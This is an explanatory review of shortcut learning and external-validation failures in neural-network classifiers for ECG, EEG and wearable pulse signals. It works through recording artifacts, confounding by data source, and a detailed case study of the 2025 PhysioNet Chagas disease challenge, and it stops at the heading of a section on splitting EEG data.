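# Shortcut learning and external validation failures in AI for ECG, EEG and wearable signals

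## How a classifier can learn the recording instead of the patient

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the electrical activity of the heart, and an electroencephalogram (EEG) records that of the brain. A photoplethysmogram (PPG) is an optical recording of the pulse, like those made by smartwatches. Doctors have long read ECGs and EEGs by eye. Researchers and companies now train neural networks on all three signals to detect irregular heart rhythms, heart failure, seizures and much else.

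Such a network is a classifier that takes a recording and returns a score for how likely some diagnosis is. Its developers supply thousands of recordings labeled with the diagnosis, rather than a description of the disease, and a training procedure adjusts the network until its scores fit those labels. The network can use anything in the recording that improves the fit, including features unrelated to illness, such as traces of the machine, its filter settings, the local power supply or the software that saved the file. Relying on such features is called shortcut learning. For example, if a hospital records its sickest patients on one machine and everyone else on another, a network can perform very well by telling the machines apart. It will then fail at the next hospital, where patients aren't divided between machines in the same way.

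### What the signals measure

Each heartbeat starts as an electrical impulse in the heart's own pacemaker. The impulse crosses the upper chambers (a small bump on the ECG, the P wave), pauses, and then spreads through the lower chambers (the tall, narrow QRS complex), which then recover (the T wave). Cardiologists look for signs of a heart attack in the ST segment, the stretch between the QRS complex and the T wave. Electrodes on the skin record this activity as a signal of 0.01 to 4 millivolts (thousandths of a volt), at frequencies from 0.05 to 150 hertz (cycles per second), according to *Source-level motion artifact suppression in wearable electrodes* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026).

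The EEG is weaker still, 5 to 300 millionths of a volt, because the summed activity of many neurons must pass through fluid, bone and skin to reach the scalp. Its frequencies run from about 0.5 to 100 hertz, which researchers divide into bands such as beta (13 to 30 hertz) and gamma (above 30). An EEG channel always measures the voltage difference between two places. The expert review *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* explains that the amplifier compares each scalp electrode with a reference electrode, usually on the ear lobe, the forehead or the bone behind the ear.

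PPG needs only a small light source and a light sensor. Blood absorbs light, so each pulse of blood into the arteries reduces the light that reaches the sensor, as *Optical Biosensors* describes. A hospital finger clip usually measures light that passes through the finger, while a watch measures light reflected by the wrist.

### What else a recording carries

The most common interference is hum from the mains. According to *Advanced Bioelectrical Signal Processing Methods*, its frequency is 50 hertz in European countries and 60 hertz in the United States, so when a dataset pools ECGs from both, one narrow frequency band can reveal which continent a recording came from. Many machines filter out the hum, but filtering leaves a notch in the spectrum at the same frequency, which a network can detect just as easily.

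Filters can also distort the medical content of a recording. Buendía-Fuentes, Arnau-Vives and colleagues (2012), in *High-Bandpass Filters in Electrocardiography*, made twelve tracings from each of 45 patients without symptoms, changing only the filter settings and the printing mode. A real-time filter that suppresses slow drift below 0.5 hertz shifted the ST segment by a clinically significant amount in 42 of them. The largest shift in each patient averaged 3 millimetres on paper, or about 0.3 millivolts at the usual scale. An elevation above 0.1 millivolts in neighbouring leads is a classical sign that someone with lasting chest pain needs urgent treatment. The filter delays some slow components of the signal more than others, which changes the shape of the wave. The same machine at the same 0.5 hertz setting caused no such ST shift in its computer-processed mode, where software can run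 the filter forwards and then backwards to cancel the delays. A dataset description that lists only the cut-off frequency would therefore leave out this difference.

The file format can also indicate where a recording came from. A device that takes 250 samples a second cannot capture anything above 125 hertz, so converting its recordings to 500 samples a second leaves the upper half of the spectrum empty. Networks usually need inputs of one length, so developers pad short recordings with zeros, which then show which collection used short recordings. Amplitude resolution, the size of the smallest voltage step a file can store, also differs between devices.

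EEG laboratories differ in nearly all of these settings at once. *Time to Move Again* sampled at 500 hertz, used the tip of the nose as reference and removed everything above 20 hertz. *Detection of self-paced reaching movement intention from EEG signals* sampled at 2,048 hertz, reduced that to 256, and subtracted the average of all channels from each one. Both sets of choices are reasonable, but a network that received files from both laboratories could sort them by laboratory without learning anything about brains. Even the location of an eye blink in the recording depends on the reference. According to *Methodological aspects of EEG and body dynamics measurements during motion*, a blink appears mostly in the frontal channels with an average reference and in every channel with a nose reference.

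Some contamination comes from the patient's own body. Muscles of the scalp, jaw and neck produce electrical activity at roughly 20 to 300 hertz (*High-frequency brain activity and muscle artifacts in MEG/EEG*), which overlaps the beta and gamma bands. *Managing electromyogram contamination in scalp recordings* measured how much of this activity remains after the usual cleaning methods by comparing ordinary recordings from six healthy volunteers with recordings from the same people under full paralysis. Above 25 hertz, the muscle signal exceeded the brain signal by a margin that grew with frequency, and the paper concluded that few psychiatric findings on beta or gamma power are reliable. If patients with a disorder tense their jaws more than the control group does, a classifier may learn to detect muscle tension instead of the disorder's effect on the brain.

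Movement can shift an electrode and add 200 to 300 millivolts, many times the heart's own signal. Filtering removes some of both because much of the disturbance falls in the same frequency range as the signal. In PPG, the body site, the way the sensor sits on the skin and the colour of the light all change the shape of the pulse wave (Charlton, Allen and colleagues, 2023, *The 2023 wearable photoplethysmography roadmap*). A recording's provenance consists of its device, site, electrode reference, filters, sampling rate, date and later processing.

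### Shortcuts and their neighbours

The term shortcut learning comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. Its toy example is a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could separate them by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. It learned to use position, so it did well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than chance when the researchers moved the objects.

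Researchers have used these terms loosely ever since. Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, criticize researchers for using all the terms in the title for one underlying problem, mostly without defining them. For medical recordings, it is useful to distinguish four problems, because each needs a different remedy.

From here on, a *shortcut* means a cue that predicts the label in the collected data but is not the condition the model should detect, and that stops predicting the label elsewhere. *A Review of the Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Electrophysiology* (Gerlt, Chaudhary and Olafiranye, 2026) gives a simple example in which many training examples of atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm, happen to have a heart rate near 88 beats per minute. A network may then learn to detect that rate instead of the disease,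 and miss patients with atrial fibrillation whose hearts beat faster or slower. The network's spurious objective is what it in effect tracks, which here is a heart rate.

A *confounder* is a factor associated with both the recording and the diagnosis. For example, a cardiac ward may have its own ECG machine and sicker patients than the rest of the hospital. The ward is a confounder whether or not anyone trains a model, and the machine's effect on the signal is a shortcut that a model could learn.

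*Leakage* is a testing fault in which information about the test recordings reaches the model during training. This can happen when the same person appears in both the training and test sets and the network can recognise that person. A better split fixes leakage, but it doesn't stop the model from relying on traces left by the ward's machine, because the held-out recordings contain them too.

*Case mix* means the kinds of patients in a dataset and how severe their disease is. A model that uses only the heart's signal may still do worse in a clinic where the disease is milder and harder to detect. This is an ordinary limit of the model and can occur without any misleading cue.

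### What a test score measures

Sensitivity, or the true-positive rate, is the share of sick people whom a classifier flags. Specificity is the share of healthy people whom it does not flag, and the false-positive rate is one minus the specificity. All three depend on the threshold score at which the classifier flags a person. Lowering the threshold increases sensitivity but reduces specificity. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not depend on a chosen threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen sick person gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

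Internal validation tests a classifier on held-out recordings from the same sources (hospitals, datasets or studies) as its training data. External validation uses sources that had no part in training. The results can differ widely. Gerlt and colleagues cite a Mayo Clinic network that looks for signs of past or future atrial fibrillation in normal-looking ECGs. Its AUROC was 0.87 internally and about 0.62 in one external population study. A shortcut could cause a drop that large, but so could a change in case mix from clinic patients to the general population, and the two AUROCs alone are not enough to tell which did.

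A shortcut alone can produce a high internal score. Suppose two hospitals each supply 1,000 recordings, and 80% of the recordings from hospital A but only 10% of those from hospital B come from patients with the disease. A rule that labels every recording from A diseased and every recording from B healthy would be correct for 1,700 of the 2,000 recordings, or 85%, without using any information about the heart.

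| | Diseased | Healthy | Answer of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 800 | 200 | diseased |
| Hospital B | 100 | 900 | healthy |
| Both | 900 | 1,100 | |

The rule identifies 800 of the 900 diseased patients, a sensitivity of 89%, and wrongly flags 200 of the 1,100 healthy ones, a specificity of 82%. The AUROC is the share of all pairs of one diseased and one healthy patient that the rule ranks correctly, with ties counted as half. There are 900 × 1,100 = 990,000 such pairs. In 800 × 900 = 720,000 of them, the diseased patient comes from A and the healthy one from B, so the rule ranks them correctly. In another 250,000 (800 × 200 in A plus 100 × 900 in B), both patients come from the same hospital and tie. The rule ranks the remaining 20,000 incorrectly. The AUROC is therefore (720,000 + 125,000) / 990,000, or about 0.85.

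Suppose two hospitals contribute equal numbers of patients to a dataset, each hospital uses a different recording machine, and 80% of patients at one and 10% at the other have the disease. A classifier that only recognizes the machine would have an AUROC of 0.85 on the pooled recordings, and many published medical classifiers score no higher. Within either hospital, its AUROC would be exactly 0.5 because every patient would get the same score. If the hospitals kept their machines but exchanged patients, the pooled AUROC would drop to 0.15. Testing on a random fifth of the pooled recordings would not expose the problem, because each hospital's disease rate would be about the same in that fifth as in the training data.

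### Hospital cues in practice

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reported nearly the same pattern in chest X-rays and became the standard early demonstration of the problem. In its data, 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. A network trained on both sources reached 0.931 on the pooled test set, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai, 0.733 within the NIH, and 0.815 at an outside network in Indiana.

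Geirhos and colleagues later overstated the problem when they cited this network as one that predicted reasonably well "without learning much about pneumonia at all". A network that had learned only to identify the hospital would have scored 0.5 within each hospital. This one had learned a fair amount about lungs and also used the hospital in its predictions, which is probably more common than relying on the hospital alone, and harder to notice.

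In a further experiment, Zech and colleagues drew 10,000 patients each from Mount Sinai and the NIH, kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%, and varied only how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. With 5% at each hospital, the network scored 0.739 internally and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the internal score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641, so a developer who looked only at internal results would have picked the model that did worse in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are rough, but the design leaves little doubt that the uneven division of cases caused the change.

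This shortcut can also arise within one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%).

Even two units of the same model of machine may differ enough for a classifier to tell them apart. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) studied photoacoustic imaging, which sends laser pulses into tissue and records the ultrasound they produce. They had images of 295 people, with and without narrowed leg arteries, from two units of one commercial device. After a five-step correction for known hardware faults, a network still distinguished the units with an AUROC of 1.0, and with 0.98 from a patch of tissue 3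 millimetres square. Detecting the disease was much harder, with an AUROC of about 0.77. The units were different versions of the model, one with European CE marking and one without, so two identical units might be harder to distinguish.

That gap matters because training tends to favour whichever cue is easier to learn. Bender and colleagues trained disease classifiers on subsets in which the correlation between device and disease varied. Bias was already visible at a correlation of 0.25, which in a balanced dataset means that 62.5% of the people recorded on one device are sick and 37.5% on the other. When device and disease were uncorrelated in training, the classifier's performance stayed stable however the test set paired them, although its inner layers still carried information about the device. Decodability (how well the device can be identified from the signal or the network's internals)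 is therefore different from reliance (how much the decisions change when only that cue or its link with the label changes). Classifiers can learn the same kind of shortcut from pooled ECG collections when the diagnosis is correlated with the source, as it was in a public challenge on detecting Chagas disease, a parasitic infection that can damage the heart.

### Why equal scores do not settle what a model has learned

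D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) named the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, first posted in 2020. A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. The stars and moons are a small example, since three different rules all get a perfect score. In a medical example, D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to grade eye disease from photographs of the retina. The networks differed only in the random seed, an arbitrary number that sets the starting point and the order of training. They scored alike on the standard test, so a buyer could not have used those scores to choose between them, but their scores diverged on pictures from a type of camera that was absent from training.

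In the two-hospital example, too, a network that uses the heart's signal well enough to reach 0.85 and a rule that uses only the hospital get the same score on the pooled test. Telling them apart requires testing on data where the cue doesn't predict the diagnosis, such as recordings from a single hospital, a single device or a new site.

Testing at a new site may also fail to reveal a shortcut if the cue comes from a medical practice that the sites share. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a chest tube. A network that detects the tube instead of the collapse may do well at many hospitals because they all use tubes, but it would miss a collapsed lung in a patient who has just arrived in the emergency department and has no tube yet.

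## Checking whether the diagnosis is tied to the data source

A developer can find many ties between source and diagnosis before training a disease model. The first step is to count the diagnoses in each source, because this takes minutes and often shows what to look for in the later checks. The developer can then try to predict the diagnosis from the metadata (facts stored with the signal, such as which machine recorded it), then the source from the signal, and finally the diagnosis from a single artifact such as mains hum.

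A 2025 public competition on Chagas disease is a good test case for these checks. In its training data, the diagnosis was closely tied to the data source, and the organizers scored the finished models on groups of patients whose data no team had seen.

### The competition and its score

Chagas disease comes from a parasite that insects spread in Central and South America. PhysioNet's *Detection of Chagas Disease from the ECG*, the competition's official page, reports about 6.5 million infected people and nearly 10,000 deaths a year. Early on, most people have mild symptoms or none. Later, the infection can damage the heart muscle and its electrical pathways, which often changes the ECG. A blood test can detect the infection, but testing capacity is limited. The organizers therefore asked for software that ranks people by their ECGs so that clinics can test the highest-ranked people first.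 They received more than 1,300 entries from 111 teams.

The organizers assumed that a clinic can test about 5% of people, so a model's challenge score is the share of all infected people who are among the 5% it ranks highest. In a town of 1,000 people with 20 infections, a score of 0.30 means that six of the 20 are among the 50 highest-ranked people. A random ranking would include one of them on average, for a score of 0.05. A score of 0.10 is therefore twice as good as chance, while 0.06 is barely better.

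### Counting the diagnoses in each source

The public training data came from three collections.

| | SaMi-Trop | PTB-XL | CODE-15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Brazil, 2011–2012 | Germany, 1989–1996 | Brazil, 2010–2016 |
| ECGs | 1,631 | 21,799 | about 336,000 |
| Share with Chagas | 100% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Basis of the label | blood test | presumed from geography | patient's own report |
| Samples per second | 400 | 500 | 400 |
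| Usual length | 7.3 or 10.2 seconds | 10 seconds | 7.3 or 10.2 seconds |

Two of the three sources each contain only one label. If a model were trained on SaMi-Trop and PTB-XL alone, any feature that perfectly separated Brazilian from German recordings would also separate sick from healthy patients with an AUROC of 1.0.

CODE-15% contains both labels, which weakens the link between diagnosis and source but doesn't remove it. Consider a rule that uses only the source of each recording and ranks all of SaMi-Trop first, CODE-15% next in random order, and PTB-XL last. The pool has about 8,000 positive recordings, some 6,400 of them from CODE-15%. The top 5% of the ranking contains about 18,000 recordings. Of these, 1,631 are from SaMi-Trop, all positive, and the other 16,300 or so are from CODE-15%, of which 1.9%, about 310, are positive. The rule therefore finds about 1,940 of the 8,000 positives,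 a challenge score of 0.24. The competition's winner scored 0.323 on the hidden test data, so 0.24 looks respectable even though the rule doesn't use the ECG signal. Within any one source, the same rule would score 0.05.

The AUROC of this rule is only about 0.63, which might not raise concern. The challenge score is more sensitive to the rule because it depends on the top of the ranking, where the all-positive SaMi-Trop recordings sit. Leaving out PTB-XL would hardly help, since the rule's challenge score would still be 0.24 and its AUROC would fall only to 0.60. In the full pool, SaMi-Trop is the bigger problem, although the German recordings in PTB-XL look more out of place.

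A count like this estimates how much a model could gain by recognizing the source. It doesn't show whether a network can recognize the source or would do so in practice. Even when rates are equal across sources, the same problem can arise inside one hospital, as it did with the portable X-ray machines at Mount Sinai, so the count is worth repeating by machine, department and year wherever the records allow it.

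### Predicting the diagnosis from the metadata

A count covers one factor at a time. To examine several together, a developer can train a simple classifier on the metadata alone, without the signal. In the competition, each recording came with a small text file that gave its sampling rate and number of samples. PhysioNet's example file also names the source, on the line directly below the Chagas label.

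A low score on this check can be misleading when data are pooled. Across all three collections, a classifier that used only the sampling rate would have an AUROC of about 0.53, because 94% of the negative recordings have the same 400 hertz rate as the positives. But in SaMi-Trop and PTB-XL combined, the sampling rate predicts every diagnosis correctly. Developers should therefore run the check on each pair of sources as well as on the whole pool.

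In *Transfer learning for predicting acute myocardial infarction using electrocardiograms*, Nyström, Björkelund and colleagues (2025) studied 44,370 emergency visits for chest pain at eight hospitals in Skåne, southern Sweden. Their networks used one early ECG per visit to predict a heart attack diagnosis within 30 days, and the best reached an AUROC of about 0.85. To test whether differences between ECG machines could explain any of this performance, they trained a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) on metadata that included each machine's location, software version and cart ID number. Its AUROC was 0.495, no better than guessing. They described the result as "dispelling our worries about ECG-machine related shortcuts".

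The result deserves some confidence because the two test sets together held about 12,700 visits and 740 heart attacks, enough to estimate an AUROC near 0.5 to within roughly 0.02. The study design also supports it. Every patient had come to an emergency department with chest pain, and every diagnosis came from the same national register, so there was no obvious reason for most of the heart attacks to be recorded on one machine.

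This check does not fully rule out a link between the diagnosis and the data source. The forest had only about 1,400 heart attacks to learn from, and if these were spread over many carts, it could easily have missed a weak link between cart and diagnosis. The metadata also include only what someone recorded. When a patient had no ECG from the first three hours after arrival, Nyström and colleagues used one from before arrival, partly to include recordings by paramedics. Patients who come by ambulance may well be sicker, and the check would catch a cue from ambulance machines only if the metadata distinguished those machines from the hospitals' own. The finding also applies only to these eight hospitals and this diagnosis. If developers added a hospital with newer machines and more heart attacks, they would have to repeat the check.

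Nyström and colleagues also tested whether extra training had helped their networks only by teaching them to infer age and sex. They had first trained the networks to predict age and sex from about 840,000 other ECGs, and this improved the later heart attack predictions. To find out why, they fitted a simple statistical model to each patient's age, sex and network score together. For their strongest network, this combination had an AUROC of 0.814 without the extra training and 0.850 when the network had first learned to predict age. The improvement therefore came from something beyond age and sex. Age isn't a shortcut in the sense used here, because older people have more heart attacks at any hospital, but the same comparison works for a ward or a machine. Developers can give a simple model the ward or machine and measure how much adding the network's score improves its predictions.

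### Predicting the source from the signal

The signal can contain traces of recording conditions that nobody wrote down. A developer can look for them by training a network to predict the source of each recording.

In a 2026 paper, Mørch-Pedersen, Nørregaard and Graff pooled 70,075 ECGs from four Danish cohorts and the UK Biobank, a large British health study, and trained a network to identify which cohort each ECG came from. The network was right for 93.4% of the ECGs. Accuracy can overstate performance when cohorts differ in size, since a model that always named a cohort with 80% of the recordings would be right 80% of the time. The researchers therefore also reported the F1 score, which combines the share of a cohort's ECGs that the network finds with the share of its guesses for that cohort that are correct. The lower F1 score of 77.1% suggests that the network did worse on the smaller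 cohorts.

The researchers could not find out how the network told the sources apart. They looked at the ECG machines, the software, and the patients' age, sex and other illnesses, and none of these explained its performance. Correcting the known differences may therefore not make pooled data safe, because a network may still tell the sources apart by a difference nobody has identified.

Mørch-Pedersen and colleagues examined when this ability does harm. They compared an outcome that is easy to read from an ECG, the patient's sex, with a difficult one, diabetes, and varied whether the outcome was equally common in all the cohorts. The cohort biased the model only when the outcome was both difficult and unevenly distributed. If every cohort has the same rate of diabetes, knowing the cohort doesn't help to predict it. And if the ECG already predicts the outcome well, as it does for sex (the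 larger networks in the Swedish study reached an AUROC of 0.96), knowing the cohort adds little. The disease in Bender and colleagues' photoacoustic images was much harder to detect than the device, which fits this pattern.

Two outcomes, sex and diabetes, are too few to show how hard a diagnosis has to be to detect before shortcut learning becomes a risk, and many diagnoses must fall between them in difficulty. Chagas disease still looks high-risk, because signs of the infection are often faint or absent and its rates in the three training collections are 0%, 1.9% and 100%.

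Mørch-Pedersen and colleagues recommend training a model to separate the cohorts whenever this kind of confounding is possible, and using it to estimate how strong the bias could be. To quantify this, one can replace each recording's predicted source with that source's disease rate and calculate the AUROC of the result. If it is close to the disease model's AUROC, the disease model's score is poor evidence that it has learned anything about the disease.

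A network may also tell two sources apart by differences in their patients rather than their machines. It helps to compare only people with the same diagnosis and of similar age and sex. In *Detecting Chagas Disease from the ECG with Sharpness Aware Minimization*, for example, Haidamous, Hempel and colleagues (2025) used adversarial training to suppress source information inside their network. They trained the source classifier only on Chagas-negative recordings because PTB-XL has no Chagas cases, so any sign of the disease would have pointed to CODE-15%.

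That precaution doesn't work for SaMi-Trop, which has no negative recordings. A developer could compare its patients with the positive ones in CODE-15%, but the two groups probably differ in severity. *Biomarker-Based Pretraining for Chagas Disease Screening in Electrocardiograms* (Stenhede and Ranjbar, 2026) describes the SaMi-Trop patients as people with chronic Chagas heart disease, while the CODE-15% group includes anyone who reported an infection. A network that separated the two groups might be responding to severity rather than data source, so no version of the check can isolate the effect of source for this pair. Even without this problem, the check only shows whether a network can identify the source from the recordings, and developers would still need to test the disease model itself to see whether it relies on that information.

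### Predicting the diagnosis from one artifact

Another check is to pick a feature that can't contain information about the disease and measure how well it predicts the diagnosis. SaMi-Trop and PTB-XL differ in at least three such features.

Mains electricity runs at 60 hertz in Brazil and 50 hertz in Germany. In a dataset made up of these two collections, each diagnosis comes from only one country, so a model can infer the diagnosis from the mains hum or from the notch left by filtering it out.

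The difference in sampling rate remains detectable whether or not the developer converts the files to a common rate. After conversion to 500 samples a second, the band from 200 to 250 hertz is empty in the Brazilian recordings, while the German ones may have noise there. Without conversion, a QRS complex that lasts a tenth of a second takes up 40 samples in a Brazilian file and 50 in a German one, so German hearts would appear slower and their waves wider to a network whose unit of time is the sample.

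Recording length can also reveal the source. The longest CODE-15% recordings have 4,096 samples, or 10.24 seconds at 400 hertz. If a developer converts every recording to 400 hertz and fills the shorter ones with zeros up to that length, each 10-second German recording will end in exactly 96 zeros. The Brazilian recordings will have either no zeros or nearly 1,200. In the last third of a second, a German recording would switch from signal to zeros, while a Brazilian one would be all signal or all zeros. A network could use this difference to tell them apart without learning anything about the heart.

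In *Evaluating Auxiliary Pretraining and Fine-Tuning Across Heterogeneous Datasets*, Singstad, Eidheim and colleagues cut every recording to seven seconds because padding SaMi-Trop's short recordings could have taught the network to associate zeros with Chagas disease. In *A ResNet with CBAM Attention Module Ensemble to Detect Chagas Disease*, Sanchez, Perez-Herrero and colleagues aimed to reduce bias from the database, but they cut or padded recordings to 3,000 samples at 400 hertz, or 7.5 seconds. This adds about 80 zeros to the end of the 7.3-second Brazilian recordings but none to the German ones.

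In *On Spurious Features When Predicting Chagas*, Dupont and Povinelli tested directly for an artifact. Using all three collections, they trained a logistic regression (one of the simplest classifiers) on a single feature, the signal strength at the mains frequencies of 50 and 60 hertz. It separated patients with and without Chagas better than chance. They also found that more sophisticated methods use such features when they are available.

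Dupont and Povinelli suppressed the mains frequencies and then screened their other features for ties to the data source. They trained small decision trees on one feature at a time and compared the errors for recordings with the same label but different sources: SaMi-Trop positives against CODE-15% positives, and PTB-XL negatives against CODE-15% negatives. If a feature reflects only the disease, its errors should be distributed similarly in both sources. They compared the distributions with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and rejected features whose gap was too large to attribute to chance.

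The idea is good because it holds the diagnosis fixed while the source changes, but it may also throw out useful features. Positive patients in SaMi-Trop are probably sicker than those in CODE-15%, and their labels are more reliable, so a real sign of heart damage could differ between the two groups and fail the test. With enough recordings, the test will also reject a feature over a difference too small to matter.

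A decision tree trained on the remaining spectral features, up to 170 hertz, had an official challenge score of 0.091. Another, which also used hand-designed ECG features, scored 0.150. These low scores don't measure how much the artifacts had contributed to performance, because decision trees on hand-designed features would probably score below a large neural network anyway, and the screening may have removed some medical information. An above-chance result for mains hum can't show that a particular network uses it, but it does prove that the hum is in the data and is associated with the diagnosis. That is reason enough to remove the hum or break the association.

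Removing the obvious artifacts may not be enough. After dealing with the padding, Singstad and colleagues converted all their recordings to 100 samples a second, which should remove everything above 50 hertz, including the 60-hertz hum and the telltale empty band. They then trained the same type of network on different combinations of the collections and submitted each version for scoring on hidden data.

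| Training data | Challenge score on hidden validation data |
|---|---|
| SaMi-Trop and PTB-XL | 0.066 |
| CODE-15% pretraining (age, sex, ECG findings), then SaMi-Trop and PTB-XL | 0.040 |
| CODE-15% alone | 0.143 |
| SaMi-Trop and CODE-15% | 0.316 |

When all the positives came from Brazil and all the negatives from Germany, the network did about as well as chance. Singstad and colleagues thought it had probably become "a dataset classifier rather than a Chagas classifier". The amount of data also differed, since SaMi-Trop and PTB-XL together have about 23,000 recordings and CODE-15% has more than ten times as many. But the pretrained version had already been trained on the large Brazilian collection and still scored 0.040, so a shortage of recordings can't fully explain the result. Singstad and colleagues also considered that features learned for age and ECG findings may not suit Chagas.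 Adding SaMi-Trop's firm positives to CODE-15% more than doubled the score, so an all-positive collection can be useful when most of the negatives come from similar recordings.

Ikurumi (2025), in *OpenHeart*, trained models on the same two collections and also tested them on CODE-15%. A network trained on single-lead waveforms, with 803 recordings from each collection, had an AUROC of 0.936 in cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the training data for testing. Its AUROC on CODE-15% was 0.356. A simpler classifier that used only the intervals between heartbeats scored 0.683 in cross-validation and 0.690 on CODE-15%. Those intervals contain no mains hum or filter traces, so the classifier had fewer cues to which collection a recording came from.

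Ikurumi attributed the network's fall to overfitting and possible biases in the data. Ordinary overfitting, in which a network memorizes its training examples, would pull the AUROC towards 0.5. A value well below 0.5 means that the network usually ranked healthy people above sick ones, so something it had associated with Chagas must have been more common among the healthy people in CODE-15%. Ikurumi did not test what that was. The paper describes cutting the recordings to seven seconds but doesn't mention converting them to a common sampling rate, so a difference in sampling rate is one possible cause to check. On the competition's hidden test data, the network scored 0.056 and the interval-based approach did little better at 0.078, so avoiding the shortcut was not enough to produce a useful screening tool.

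### What happened on the hidden cohorts

The organizers had taken several precautions. They included CODE-15%, where both labels come from the same network of clinics. They augmented the data (usually this means adding altered copies of recordings) to make models more robust to new sources. They kept the validation and test recordings private and took them only from cohorts that had reliable labels and were not in the training data. During the competition, teams received feedback based on recordings from one Brazilian cohort, REDS-II. The final test used more REDS-II recordings and recordings from two other Brazilian cohorts, SaMi-Trop 3 and ELSA-Brasil.

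The median challenge score was 0.279 on the REDS-II validation data and about the same on the REDS-II test data. It was 15% lower on SaMi-Trop 3 (0.236) and 64% lower on ELSA-Brasil (0.100). The share of infected people was the same in all three cohorts, about 2%, so prevalence can't explain the lower scores.

The mains-frequency cue in the training data cannot easily explain this, because all three cohorts are from Brazil. A model that had learned to treat 60-hertz hum as a sign of Chagas would raise everyone's score by a similar amount, which wouldn't help it to rank them. It would do badly on every cohort, including the validation data. The near-chance scores of the models trained only on SaMi-Trop and PTB-XL fit that pattern. Another shortcut, or a different kind of explanation, is needed for a median that starts at 0.279 and then falls on particular cohorts.

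The most likely explanation is case mix. SaMi-Trop 3 has patients similar to those in REDS-II but different ECG machines and collection practices. ELSA-Brasil has different machines too, but more of its infected people have no symptoms. If Chagas hasn't yet damaged the heart, the ECG may contain little for any model to detect. Alvarez-Florez, Uyterlinde and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Cardiac Imaging to Improve ECG-Based Detection of Chagas Disease*, list results by cohort for the three best teams and for their own model, which they first trained to match ECGs with heart scans. Each cell gives the challenge score, then the AUROC.

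| | REDS-II | SaMi-Trop 3 | ELSA-Brasil |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place | 0.468 / 0.777 | 0.376 / 0.767 | 0.125 / 0.566 |
| Second place | 0.357 / 0.735 | 0.375 / 0.739 | 0.118 / 0.567 |
| Third place | 0.382 / 0.704 | 0.329 / 0.749 | 0.129 / 0.626 |
| Alvarez-Florez and colleagues | 0.350 / 0.739 | 0.326 / 0.773 | 0.132 / 0.556 |

The machines differed between REDS-II and SaMi-Trop 3, but the patients were similar. The winner's AUROC hardly changed, and the other three models' AUROCs rose. On ELSA-Brasil, where the patients differed as well, all four AUROCs fell sharply. If these models had relied mainly on traces of particular machines, the change of machines in SaMi-Trop 3 should have lowered their AUROCs more. The comparison therefore suggests that case mix accounts for the larger part of the fall on ELSA-Brasil. However, these are four of the strongest models, and a weaker one might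 have relied more on the machines. ELSA-Brasil's machines could also differ from the training data in some way that SaMi-Trop 3's do not. Even on ELSA-Brasil, the best models found more than twice as many infected people as random testing would.

Models trained without the German PTB-XL recordings also scored lower on new data. Stenhede and Ranjbar first trained their model to predict blood test results from ECGs made in Boston, then used only the two Brazilian collections to train it to detect Chagas disease. Its challenge score was 0.439 in cross-validation, 0.412 on the hidden validation data and 0.269 on the test data, which put it fifth of 40 ranked teams. In 2023, Jidling and colleagues had trained a network on SaMi-Trop and the full version of CODE, also without PTB-XL. Singstad and colleagues report that its AUROC was 0.80 internally and between 0.59 and 0.68 on external data. The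 winning team did include PTB-XL, so using the German recordings did not prevent a model from winning when CODE-15% supplied most of the negatives.

Label quality is a weaker explanation for the drop between cohorts, because the validation and test labels were both reliable. Poor label quality probably lowered scores in all cohorts. Stenhede and Ranjbar found 1,825 patients in CODE-15% with some ECGs labelled positive and others negative. That is under 1% of the patients in the collection, but a large number compared with its roughly 6,400 positive recordings. Self-reporting may also have taught the models a narrower version of the disease, since people who know they are infected may be the ones who have already had heart trouble. Such a model would do worst on people without symptoms, as these models did.

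How organizers assemble a test cohort can also change the score. They may have to resample a cohort's negatives to bring its prevalence to 2%. If the same negative recording appears many times and a model ranks it high, its copies displace infected people from the top 5%. This affects the challenge score more than the AUROC, so it could explain some of the differences in median score between cohorts. It doesn't explain the ELSA-Brasil result well, because the AUROC fell sharply there too.

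Few teams could have predicted all of these results from their own validation. Haidamous and colleagues scored 0.585 in cross-validation but 0.144 on the test data. Sanchez and colleagues' scores were much closer, at 0.361 locally and 0.351 on the hidden validation data, which they credited to keeping the mix of databases, ages and sexes the same in every split. But this also preserves the link between database and diagnosis, so a shortcut would work just as well in their local test as in training. The hidden validation data also came from REDS-II, the cohort on which other teams' scores held up best. Alvarez-Florez and colleagues got almost the same cross-validation AUROC with PTB-XL (0.852) as without it (0.851), so that comparison did not indicate a problem with including or excluding it.

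The usual remedy is leave-source-out cross-validation, but only one of the three sources can serve as the test set. SaMi-Trop has no negatives and PTB-XL has no positives, so an AUROC cannot be computed on either alone. That leaves CODE-15%, which has the least reliable labels of the three. Holding it out also means training on only SaMi-Trop and PTB-XL, where the source alone determines the diagnosis.

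## Splitting EEG data so that the model cannot recognise the person or the session

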